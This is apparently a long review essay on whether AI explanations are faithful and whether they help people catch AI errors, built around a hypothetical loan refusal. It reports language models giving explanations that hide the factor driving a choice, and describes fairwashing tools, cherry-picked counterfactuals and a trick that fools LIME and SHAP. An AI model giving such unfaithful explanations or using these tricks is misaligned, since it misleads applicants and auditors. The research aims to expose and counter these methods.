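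Even the clearest result is a small effect. Supplying the missing fact moved the choice in 18 more cases out of about 380 than an irrelevant sentence did, a difference of less than 5 percentage points. The relevant sentences also read more naturally in their new place. In the third of cases where the two sentences were closest in naturalness, the effect was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

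The strongest result came from adding an irrelevant sentence. With six options, the sentence changed the model's choice in 36 cases only when Rastogi attached it to the option the model had rejected, and in 9 cases only when it was attached to the option the model hadn't mentioned. The rejected option is usually the runner-up, so a small disturbance may be enough to put it ahead. Without testing an irrelevant sentence, a researcher could easily have attributed these switches to the model's stated reason. The hint test may have the same problem, because Young compared hinted questions with unchanged ones, not with questions that included an irrelevant remark. Some of the models that switched may have been uncertain and reacted more to the presence of extra text than to its content.

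As with Young's judges, small details of measurement affected the conclusions. An early version of Rastogi's software misread 17.1% of the responses it could check, recording as the model's choice an option the model had just rejected. With that error, six of the twelve comparisons would have appeared significant instead of four. A simpler and more revealing check found that in about 32% of specific rejections, the profile contained the fact cited as missing.

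Ana's explanation passes the repair test. If the bank corrects her income to 34,000 euros, her score rises to 0.51 and she gets the loan, so the stated reason mattered. The explanation fails the hint test because income wasn't the only reason that mattered. Failing the repair test wouldn't prove that a reason played no part, either. If the bank raised her recorded income to only 30,000 euros, her score would be 0.49 and the bank would still refuse her, even though income had lowered her score. Rastogi therefore says that nobody yet knows whether the models' stated reasons caused their original choices.

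### From an average to a single explanation

Mayne and colleagues report average gains and say that averages may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. In the example where accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, explanations could have corrected 9 mistakes per 100 predictions and caused none, or corrected 19 and caused 10. NSG is 0.30 either way, and someone who reads the explanations still predicts wrongly 21 times in 100.

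An average would be more useful if readers could tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, but a correct answer doesn't reliably show which is which. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) identified which earlier steps each step of a model's reasoning logically needed, then measured how much the model also relied on other steps. This extra reliance, which the paper counts as unfaithful, had only a weak or inconsistent relationship with whether the answer was right.

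Reading an explanation closely doesn't help much in judging whether it is faithful. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a language model that judged explanations from their text with a detector that used the internal states of the model that wrote them. Scores were averaged across faithful and unfaithful explanations, so guessing would give 50%. On explanations from one model, Qwen3, the judge averaged about 57% over five datasets and the detector 75%. The detector still made many mistakes, and loan officers and applicants have only the text.

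The model's confidence is a more promising sign. Liu and colleagues found that models tended to be less certain of their answers when their reasoning was unfaithful. In early experiments, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations were more helpful when the model expressed more confidence. But both findings are tendencies across many cases, so high confidence doesn't guarantee that a particular explanation is faithful.

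How useful an average is therefore depends on what someone does with it. An auditor who reads hundreds of explanations can use them to find patterns worth investigating, because a few misleading ones won't ruin the search. A loan officer can reasonably treat an explanation as a first guess about how the system will handle the next file, if someone has tested the system on loans and not just on diabetes. But telling Ana why she didn't get her loan requires her explanation to be right, and a good average makes that only somewhat more likely.

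Better evidence has to come from Ana's own case. The bank can run the model again with her correct income, and then with the original income and no postcode penalty. The scores of 0.51 and 0.52 would show that the stated reason affected the decision and that the explanation left out another. With a language model, the bank would have to repeat each run several times because the answers vary. Ana can't run these tests herself because she has no access to the model and doesn't know that her postcode is worth testing.

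## Do explanations help people notice when AI is wrong?

The loan officer is better placed than Ana to stop the mistake because she sees the system's advice before anyone acts on it and can ask for a payslip, but first she has to suspect that the advice is wrong. Many experiments have tested whether explanations make people suspicious at the right moments. Researchers give people a task and AI advice that is right in a known share of cases, and add explanations for some participants or some questions. The key results are how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

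In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) noted that in earlier studies reporting benefits from explanations, the AI was far more accurate than the participants and would have done better alone. The researchers therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools.

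On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw an explanation reached 88%. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other two tasks either. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's chosen answer tended to help people when the answer was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy.

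### Visual puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies that used explanations from newer language models. The participants, science and engineering students, earned money for each correct answer.

In the first study, 27 students solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed eight panels of shapes that followed a pattern, and students picked the missing ninth from eight options. They first answered alone, then could change their answer after seeing the AI's answer and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a few lines of text from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap, which colours the parts of the picture that most affected another model's score.

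| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved participants' accuracy, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. The explanation didn't improve accuracy further, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants were correct in 33.7% of cases both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.8% to 62.0%, a drop that could easily be chance. With only 27 participants, though, the study could have missed a modest effect.

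The second study gave 100 students ten hard puzzles each, chosen so that the AI was right on six. One group of twenty worked alone and was correct 24.6% of the time. The other four groups saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a text explanation, a heatmap or the probability the model gave to each option. They scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them.

Students who read text explanations chose the AI's answer in 84.2% of the cases where it was right, but found the correct solution in only 16.2% of the cases where it was wrong. Cohen and colleagues call the second figure error recovery, which is stricter than rejecting wrong advice because the student must also find the right option among the other seven. For students who saw probabilities instead of text, the figures were 75.8% and 37.5%. The differences in error recovery were not statistically significant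 (p = 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05), and the two groups saw answers from different models, on puzzles chosen separately for each, so the study does not establish that fluent text hides mistakes. The researchers originally called their paper "The Persuasion Paradox" but have since dropped that title.

The third study suggests the opposite. Eighty students, again in groups of twenty, answered ten LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was correct on six of them.

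| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Experts' explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were significantly more accurate than every other group and were the only group to exceed the AI's own accuracy of 60%. They still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected.

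The evidence on error recovery is weaker than the percentages suggest, because it comes from only four questions. The AI got these wrong, so each group of twenty students had 80 chances to correct a mistake. Students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations did so 38 times, compared with 22 for those who saw only the answer. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The evidence for the gain in accuracy is stronger, because separate comparisons between the groups support it.

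### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 US adults eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. A fictional assistant called Theta answered every question. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Half the answers were wrong, so overall accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

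| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 21.8% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people follow more of Theta's answers, both right and wrong. Sources made them follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but adding an explanation to the sources undid most of the improvement on wrong answers. The rejection rates were very low partly because Kim and colleagues kept only questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed.

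Explanations also made people less likely to have follow-up questions. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation or sources, 65.3% of participants wrote a question they would like to ask. When it gave an explanation, 27.6% did, and participants were more confident in their final answers. Similarly, a loan officer who is satisfied with the explanation "the applicant's income is too low" may not ask what income the bank has on file.

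Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a link to a source. When Theta was wrong and had supplied links, people who opened one gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Part of that gap may be because careful people are more likely to click. Although the sources were mostly accurate, nearly two-thirds of those who opened one still answered incorrectly.

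Some explanations contained contradictions that could reveal that the answer was wrong. In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million, which is roughly half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. Participants rejected 30.3% of the wrong answers that came with one, compared with 16.7% of those with a consistent explanation. Kim and colleagues found these contradictions in text written by language models rather than planting them, so the three questions may also have differed from the rest in other ways. If the effect is real, users will lose a useful clue as models write more consistently, unless the models' answers improve at the same rate.

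### More agreement without better judgement

A more convincing explanation doesn't necessarily make people agree with the AI more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o. Three-quarters also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked the model to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

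None of the explanations significantly changed accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often than when they saw only its prediction. Merely persuasive ones had a slightly weaker effect that was not significant, and with extremely persuasive ones agreement tapered off, perhaps because people found the exaggerated language unconvincing. When Marusich and colleagues separated right predictions from wrong ones, they found that much of the extra agreement was with wrong ones. They present this result as exploratory and report no statistical test of it. It is still striking because participants learned after every case whether they had been right, which gave them a chance to become more careful.

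Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated the two effects more clearly. They asked 240 people with experience of used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1's advice was right for three-quarters of the cars. Explanations significantly raised the share of right advice that people followed, from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they rejected fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, but this change was not significant.

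For every 100 cars, that means people made about 3.5 more correct decisions where the AI was right and 0.6 fewer where it was wrong. People therefore made better decisions with explanations, but mainly because they deferred more often to a system that was more accurate than they were. Even the best group was right only 66.9% of the time, so the buyers would have done better to follow the AI every time.

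The figures are consistent with a small improvement in judgement. In the car study, explanations increased agreement by 4.7 percentage points when the advice was right and by 2.3 when it was wrong. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the increases without sources were 11.0 and 4.6 points. If explanations only made answers more persuasive, agreement would have risen by about the same amount in both cases, unless people already agreed with wrong answers so often that it could not rise much further. But the difference was not significant in Mishra and colleagues' data, and Kim and colleagues don't report a significant one either.

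Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two partial assessments, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two agreed, seeing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they rejected from 37.5% to 25.0%. Agreement didn't make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had selected listings on which it was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments conflicted, seeing them made almost no difference. A bank could falsely reassure its officer in the same way by showing two scores for Ana, one for her ability to pay the instalments and one for her overall risk. If both used the wrong income, they could agree because both were too low.

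### Noticing a flaw in the explanation itself

An officer might also notice a flaw in the explanation, whatever she thinks of the advice. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online workers one case each. Each case included a picture, a short description of a situation, an AI model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system with similar cases.

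| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People usually caught contradictions and inventions but missed most omissions. Some of the 39.4% were probably guessing, since 15.5% reported an error even when the reasoning was sound. When Park and colleagues examined the unaltered reasoning of six models, omissions were the most common flaw there too, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of cases. Ana's explanation also has an omission, and it contains no contradiction for the officer to catch.

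Participants who missed a planted flaw agreed with the verdict almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning (4.08 versus 4.21), while those who noticed one agreed less (3.30). This doesn't prove that noticing the flaw changed their minds, because people who already agreed with the verdict may have read the reasoning less critically.

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" in some versions and "definitely" in others. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with confident wording, though their agreement and trust hardly changed. These averages seem to include the sound explanations, because the average for the three kinds of flawed reasoning alone is about 58%. Part of the drop may therefore come from fewer false alarms.

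Even these detection rates may be too high for ordinary work, because participants were asked whether there was an error, which prompted them to look for one. A loan officer, for example, wouldn't get that prompt. The main results also combine right and wrong verdicts, and participants made no decisions with the model's help, so the study doesn't show how many bad decisions result from flaws that people miss.

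Prompting people to be careful with AI advice can also make them reject good advice. In Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, 400 participants answered LSAT questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with a language model's advice. Some saw a warning to check the advice, some saw highlighting on the words the model was least certain of, and some got guidance without a direct answer. These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people follow less advice of any kind. Only the warning improved appropriate reliance, and only on the LSAT questions. In some conditions, people's confidence rose more after they had wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than after they had chosen correctly.

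### Whether faithfulness changes what users do

None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 varied whether the explanations were faithful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations give reasons why an answer is correct and may not describe how the model reached it. If users respond the same way to faithful and unfaithful explanations, making explanations more faithful won't protect them from wrong advice, even if it helps an auditor.

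In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) varied faithfulness directly in a study of 22 computer science students and 22 doctors. Participants saw images of butterflies or chest X-rays and said how strongly they would recommend or reject a model that had classified them. Each image came with an explanation that highlighted the part supposedly behind the classification, along with a faithfulness score. The researchers invented both the highlights and the scores so they could pair a very high score (such as 0.95) or a very low one (such as 0.05) with an area that was either relevant or irrelevant to the classification.

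People who knew the subject recommended models whose highlighted areas matched their knowledge, and paid little attention to the score. People who didn't know the subject tended to go by the score, though not all of this group's results were significant. Expertise seems to have caused the difference, because students without medical degrees judged like experts on monarch butterflies, after the researchers taught them to tell males from females, but like laypeople on X-rays.

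The experts' approach is risky. A score of 0.05 means the highlighted area reveals almost nothing about how the model works, so a sensible-looking area is no reason to trust the model. Loan officers might well accept "the applicant's income is too low" in the same way, because they know that income matters for repayment. But Han and colleagues measured opinions of imaginary models, not decisions made with a model's advice. They also printed the score next to the explanation, which a bank is unlikely to do.

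Without a score, users have to infer faithfulness from the explanation itself, and they often fail. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs of faces with the help of a model's prediction and a map of the areas that had supposedly influenced it. Some maps were sound, while others were misleading or random. Participants' guesses stayed about as close to the model's prediction with the faulty maps as with the sound ones, even when the prediction was inaccurate. They rated the sound maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71, and most called the explanations reasonable even when the highlighted areas were plainly not on the face.

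An older experiment, *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), found that people using a classifier with 97% accuracy followed its recommendations more often when its explanations were faithful than when they were random, even though they reported the same trust in both cases. This is a good reason not to rely on questionnaires alone. But following a system that is right 97% of the time is nearly always correct, so the result can't show that faithful explanations help people catch mistakes.

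Faithfulness matters most when the full explanation contains something the reader would object to. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), experts in the subject saw either a decision model or one of three simplified explanations of it. Those who saw the model found it untrustworthy. Those who saw an explanation that didn't mention race or gender were very likely to trust the model, although the researchers had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations. Similarly, the officer at Ana's bank might change her opinion of the system if she saw the postcode penalty, but the shorter explanation gives her no reason to ask for the longer one.

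People may do better when they can compare responses. *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024) asked people to imagine a reporter using a language model to write headlines, and tested how the model's justifications affected their trust. Participants seemed able to recognise misleading justifications when they compared several responses, but not when they rated a single response. This study, too, measured only self-reported trust. In most real decisions, including Ana's, the user sees only one explanation.

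### What the reader can check

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps only if people can use it to verify the answer. Much of this evidence fits their account, and Mishra and colleagues suggest it may explain their own results. The explanations in the car study described how the AI reached its advice but added no evidence about the car, so buyers couldn't use them to confirm that the price was fair. People predicting a student's grade from a table of facts couldn't verify the prediction either. Theta's sources and contradictions, by contrast, gave people something to check, and those were what helped them reject its wrong answers.

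The LSAT result fits as well, because the question contains everything a reader needs to judge the argument. Cohen and colleagues also asked ChatGPT-5 to comment briefly on each of the four options, so a student who doubted the recommended answer could compare it with the alternatives without working them all out from scratch.

Two results are harder to explain in this way. If an explanation of a visual puzzle states a rule, such as that each row has one more triangle than the last, a reader can check it against the panels. Yet explanations of the puzzles didn't help. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people find it hard to translate words into shapes. The explanations may also have been poor, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 10 of the 16 puzzles in the first study and sometimes needed help counting the shapes.

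Readers can check LSAT answers against the text, but the results for the experts' explanations also suggest that this isn't enough to make an explanation helpful. Cohen and colleagues took these explanations from Bansal and colleagues, whose participants had done worse with them when the AI was wrong. In the newer study, accuracy was 55.5% with the experts' explanations and 72.5% with ChatGPT-5's explanations of the same questions. One possible reason for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues had written an argument for each option, including the wrong ones, so a wrong recommendation could come with a case for accepting it. ChatGPT-5's comments described how each option related to the question. No experiment has tested the effect of this difference separately from others, such as length and style.

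Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their studies can't show why explanations worked for one task and not the other, because the task, the model and the kind of explanation all differed. A proper test would keep these the same and vary only how easily people can check the explanation. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this, but anyone can check a maze's solution by tracing the path, which isn't possible with a decision on a loan application.

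A bank could run such a test with its own officers. It would plant false incomes in some files, attach a payslip to every file and give all the officers the same advice. Half would read "The applicant's income is too low", and the other half "The applicant's recorded income of 24,000 euros is too low". If the account is right, the second group should catch more of the wrong refusals, because they have a figure to compare with the payslip. But neither sentence would help an officer discover the postcode penalty, because payslips don't show it.

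## Can an acceptable reason stand in for the true one?

An explanation can be faithful and still report a morally bad reason, as when the bank tells Ana that her postcode counted against her. It can also be unfaithful because it gives a good reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

People who judge explanations by different standards disagree less than one might expect about a true report of a bad reason. Suppose a bank's lending system penalises an applicant for their postcode, and the explanation accurately reports this. Someone who wants faithfulness will accept the explanation and distrust the system. A loan officer can discount the penalty and make a better decision. Someone who judges reasons morally will object to the use of the postcode, but couldn't have objected without the report, so only the bank has a motive to hide it.

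The harder case is a good reason that played no part in the decision. Suppose the bank refuses Ana and then discovers she has a large debt. It could truthfully write that it would refuse her now because of the debt. But if it wrote that it had refused her because of the debt, that would be false, even though the debt is a good reason to refuse her, and Ana wouldn't learn about the wrong income or the postcode. A normative reason like this can support a new decision, but it can't replace the motivating reason in an account of the old one.

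### A principle that lasted for one case

Mayne and colleagues found an example while testing whether explanations help predict a model's next answer. GPT-5.2 had to decide what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. Going straight would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside, while swerving would kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, explaining that both options killed four people and that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into pedestrians. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice on similar grounds, and the researchers use its wording to summarise GPT-5.2's reasoning as a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the sexes, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve.

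In each version, the models chose the option that killed the men and spared the women. But GPT-5.2's explanation doesn't depend on sex, since swerving is just as active whoever is on the crossing. Five models used the explanation to predict GPT-5.2's next answer, and none predicted that it would switch.

This could still be chance, because the researchers asked each question only once and picked the example from 1,000 dilemmas. A model choosing at random would go straight on in the first version and swerve in the second a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions would settle the matter. If GPT-5.2 went straight on in all ten runs of the first version and swerved in all ten of the second, the chance of a random chooser doing the same would be about one in a million.

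If the switch is stable, the explanation is unfaithful, because it leaves out the fact that made the difference and cites a principle that the model stopped applying when the sexes changed.

Judging the explanation by its effect on reliance is harder, because the dilemma has no agreed right answer to score the user against. The explanation might help someone who is thinking only about the first dilemma, by offering an argument to weigh. But it would mislead an engineer who approved the model for use in cars on the understanding that it doesn't swerve into pedestrians.

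The reason is morally respectable. Many people think it is worse to steer a car into someone than to let it run on, which supports the first choice but condemns the second. An acceptable reason can therefore justify a single output without justifying the system that produced it, because a system deserves credit for a principle only if it follows that principle in similar cases. The explanation is also dishonest if it conceals the influence of sex.

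Only the second query revealed any of this, because the first answer contains no contradiction or false statement about the accident for a careful reader to notice.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White, never-married woman with a managerial job earned more than 50,000 dollars in 1994, and gave her occupation as the main reason. Its long explanation discussed the pay gap between men and women but never mentioned race or marital status. When the researchers changed her race to Black and her marital status to divorced, the model predicted that she earned less. Because both changed at once, these two queries don't show whether race, marital status or both affected the prediction.

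In another dilemma, with five deaths either way, GPT-5.2's explanation was that it had picked arbitrarily because the format required an answer, and that choosing by sex would be discrimination. This explanation may have been faithful. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't establish this, because they would have to ask the same question repeatedly to see whether the choice varied.

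### Fairwashing

Nobody planned GPT-5.2's explanation, but an organisation can also choose a flattering explanation on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, use that word for promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. To show how easy it is, they wrote a program called LaundryML, which searches for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a biased model but look fairer. It gives each candidate list a score, and lower scores are better:

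> score = (1 − β) × disagreement with the model + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in the share of people who get the favourable result. The setting β, between 0 and 1, controls how much looking fair counts relative to imitating the model, and λ keeps the list short. The program produces many candidate lists, so a dishonest company can show an auditor the most convenient one.

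The researchers tried this on a model that used US census data to predict who earned more than 50,000 dollars. The model gave the favourable prediction to men more often than to women, by 13 percentage points. The best rule list agreed with the model on 90.8% of people but had a gap of only 5.8 points. An auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important input for the model but the least important for the rule list. The results were less convincing on criminal records, where the best list reduced the racial gap from 17 points to 8 but agreed with the model only 74.8% of the time, which ought to make an auditor suspicious.

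Deceiving one person is easier than deceiving an auditor. Someone like Ana sees only one decision and one explanation, so the explanation has to match only that decision. The researchers took 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and for whom it showed bias among similar people. For each woman, LaundryML found a rule list that also rejected her but treated men and women in similar circumstances equally.

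Asking for more explanations may not expose the trick. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that a rule list a company makes to rationalise its decisions about one group of people can also rationalise its decisions about people outside that group.

A company can also fairwash without stating anything false. Mattioli and colleagues point out that a decision almost never has only one explanation, so the company can usually choose which to give. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, call a counterfactual cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the rule the provider really uses to rank them.

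In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman who earns 25,000 euros in a temporary job. If the lender's rule is to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes, it should tell her that she would have got the loan as a man earning 28,000. To avoid telling her this, it can look through the possible counterfactuals and then announce a different rule, such as the smallest overall distance from her actual details. It can then tell her that she would have got the loan as a woman of 31 with a permanent job and 26,000 euros. Both counterfactuals are true, and both rules are standard ways of choosing between them.

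Hinns and colleagues also ran a test in which an auditor had all the code and could recreate every candidate explanation. The provider claimed to choose the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided any that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor would have found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases. In 8 of the first 100, the provider had withheld a better counterfactual. At that rate, an auditor who checked ten cases chosen at random would miss the problem 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰).

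Ana couldn't do even this, because she can't generate the alternatives. The auditor wouldn't catch her bank either. The counterfactual about her income and the one about her address each change one thing, so the bank could show her either one without breaking its rule. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a similar choice by a bank and warns that it denies the applicant the chance to contest an unfair refusal. Hinns and colleagues recommend standardising the procedure and making it reproducible, instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

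Some attacks make the explanation software itself produce misleading results. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by running the model on altered copies of the case, many of which don't resemble real people. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes how Slack and colleagues exploited this by adding a detector that sent such copies to a harmless model and real cases to a biased one. The attributions looked fair because they described the harmless model.

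Attributions that aren't designed to mislead can still expose bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that several attribution methods were good at identifying biased predictions by hate-speech detectors, and that a method's success at this was unrelated to its faithfulness. But the researchers chose the methods themselves and compared many predictions, and nobody was trying to mislead them.

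### Whether human officials do any better

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people who insist on faithful explanations from AI apply a double standard, because officials' written reasons may not be their real ones either. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, discuss this argument as it applies to AI systems that assist judges. A judge's upbringing or mood may affect a verdict without appearing in the written judgment. The parties argue about the facts and reasons in that judgment, and nobody expects an account of what went on in the judge's brain. The argument is that if this is good enough for judges, a plausible approximation of how an AI system works should be good enough too.

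The comparison does show that people can argue with a decision without knowing everything that caused it. But people accept a judge's hidden motives partly because they can't test for them. Nobody can rerun a trial with a defendant of the other sex to see whether the sentence changes. Mayne and colleagues did the equivalent with GPT-5.2 by asking one more question, and Ana's bank could easily rerun her file without the postcode penalty. If the bank doesn't run that check, it can't excuse hidden reasons on the grounds that nobody can test for them.

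A judge's written reasons also restrict what the judge can do next, even if they weren't the real motive. Someone who reads two judgments can ask why a principle applied in one and not in the other, and a higher court can overturn a verdict that the stated reasons don't support. By contrast, GPT-5.2's principle didn't even hold for a mirror image of the same dilemma. An institution could impose such a restriction by committing to a principle and checking that the system's decisions conform to it. The checks, not the explanation, would then give people grounds to trust the system.

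People are not especially forgiving of human officials who give false reasons. If a loan officer turned applicants away because of their address and wrote "income too low" in their files, few would defend her by saying that low income is a good reason. A faulty system can also affect far more people than one bad judge, as Metikoš and van Domselaar point out.

The argument is stronger when a judge only consults an AI system and gives her own reasons for relying on it, and the parties can dispute those reasons. But if the explanation she receives is unfaithful, her reasons may be sincere and still be wrong about the system.

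### How faithful explanations in court must be

Whether unfaithful explanations are good enough for a court depends on why people should be able to contest its decisions. Metikoš and van Domselaar compare the answers that follow from four theories of procedural justice, which concerns how institutions reach decisions.

| Theory | Why litigants should be able to contest AI | Must the explanation be faithful? |
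|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Correcting errors benefits society | Only if the benefits exceed the costs |
| Dworkinian | People have a right to a correct decision | Yes, but not at the expense of accuracy |
| Dignitarian | Taking part respects them as rational people | No, a plausible approximation is enough |
| Relational | Being heard treats them as equals | No, but they must be able to understand it |

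They use the legal scholar Richard Posner's version of the utilitarian theory, in which courts should minimise the combined cost of mistakes and of running the procedure. Suppose a court uses AI in 10,000 traffic cases. Faithful explanations would cost 5 euros per case and prevent 100 wrongful fines, each doing 300 euros of harm. The court would spend 50,000 euros to prevent 30,000 euros of harm, so a utilitarian would do without the explanations.

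The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would object that each of those 100 people suffers an injustice, which savings for everyone else can't cancel out. An unfaithful explanation does little to prevent this, because people who rely on it look for the error in the wrong place. But Dworkin didn't think anyone has a right to the most accurate procedure possible, and he left societies to decide democratically how much to spend on accuracy. His theory also doesn't support replacing an opaque system with an interpretable one that makes more mistakes.

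Dignitarians value taking part in the proceedings even when it doesn't change the result. A court may not invent an explanation, but an approximation gives people reasons to discuss. Relational theorists focus on how institutions treat people, drawing on research showing that people care about fair treatment separately from the outcome. They want litigants to have a voice, meaning that authorities listen even when the result cannot change. An explanation about tokens and neural networks would not help someone who wants to know how the benefit rules apply to her. An unfaithful explanation in plain words could be acceptable, provided the authorities also showed that they cared about treating her fairly.

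Metikoš and van Domselaar acknowledge that a litigant could receive a friendly explanation, voice her concerns and feel respected, while the explanation hid the fault that harmed her. They still prefer the relational theory because it takes account of people who lack the time, money or knowledge to fight a case. But they add that contesting must be effective. They conclude that explanations should be specific to the case and faithful, even if this sometimes requires a less accurate system.

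Metikoš and van Domselaar say that the relational theory can do without faithfulness. They demand it because they add the idea that contesting a decision should correct mistakes, which requires people to know what produced the decision. The resulting loss of accuracy is harder to defend. They suggest that well-informed litigants might make up for it by improving the decisions, but they offer this only as a possibility.

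### Fairer decisions with invented explanations

One experiment seems to show that an explanation can make decisions fairer even if it describes no real system. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole to a series of candidates. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart. The chart showed how biased the AI was, which ethnic group it disadvantaged and which inputs contributed to the bias.

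The researchers assigned the recommendations themselves instead of using an AI, so that they could control what participants saw. Exactly half the recommendations were right for every combination of race and sex. The researchers filled the charts with random numbers, and made half show low bias and half high bias.

Accuracy hardly changed, but the gap between each participant's accuracy on Black and on White candidates shrank. The last row of the table gives the average gap expected by chance if participants are right 60% of the time regardless of the candidate's race.

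| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Racial gap in accuracy (points) | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Gap expected from chance (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

The charts may therefore have had no effect on fairness. With only four candidates of each race, one extra mistake creates a gap of 25 points, and such gaps shrink as people make more decisions. They also don't cancel out across participants, because the researchers ignored which race each gap favoured. Daish and colleagues report that a simulation before the study ruled out this problem, but that seems doubtful given the arithmetic. Giving participants the same number of decisions in each condition would have avoided the problem.

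They also found that participants became better at choosing whom to deny parole. The share of denied candidates who had reoffended was 45.3% when people decided alone and 62.8% with the charts. The first figure is odd because half of all the candidates had reoffended, so people who are right 60% of the time should usually be right in more than half of their denials. Each participant made eight decisions, so a few who denied almost nobody could have distorted the average.

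If the charts did make decisions fairer, they probably worked by reminding participants to be fair, since random numbers couldn't have helped them tell biased recommendations from unbiased ones. Daish and colleagues reject this interpretation because they varied the order of the conditions, but varying the order doesn't separate the effect of a chart from that of a reminder. To do that, they would need to compare random charts with a plain written warning and with accurate charts about a real model. Participants also often misread the charts, correctly identifying the amount of bias 65% of the time and its direction 60% of the time.

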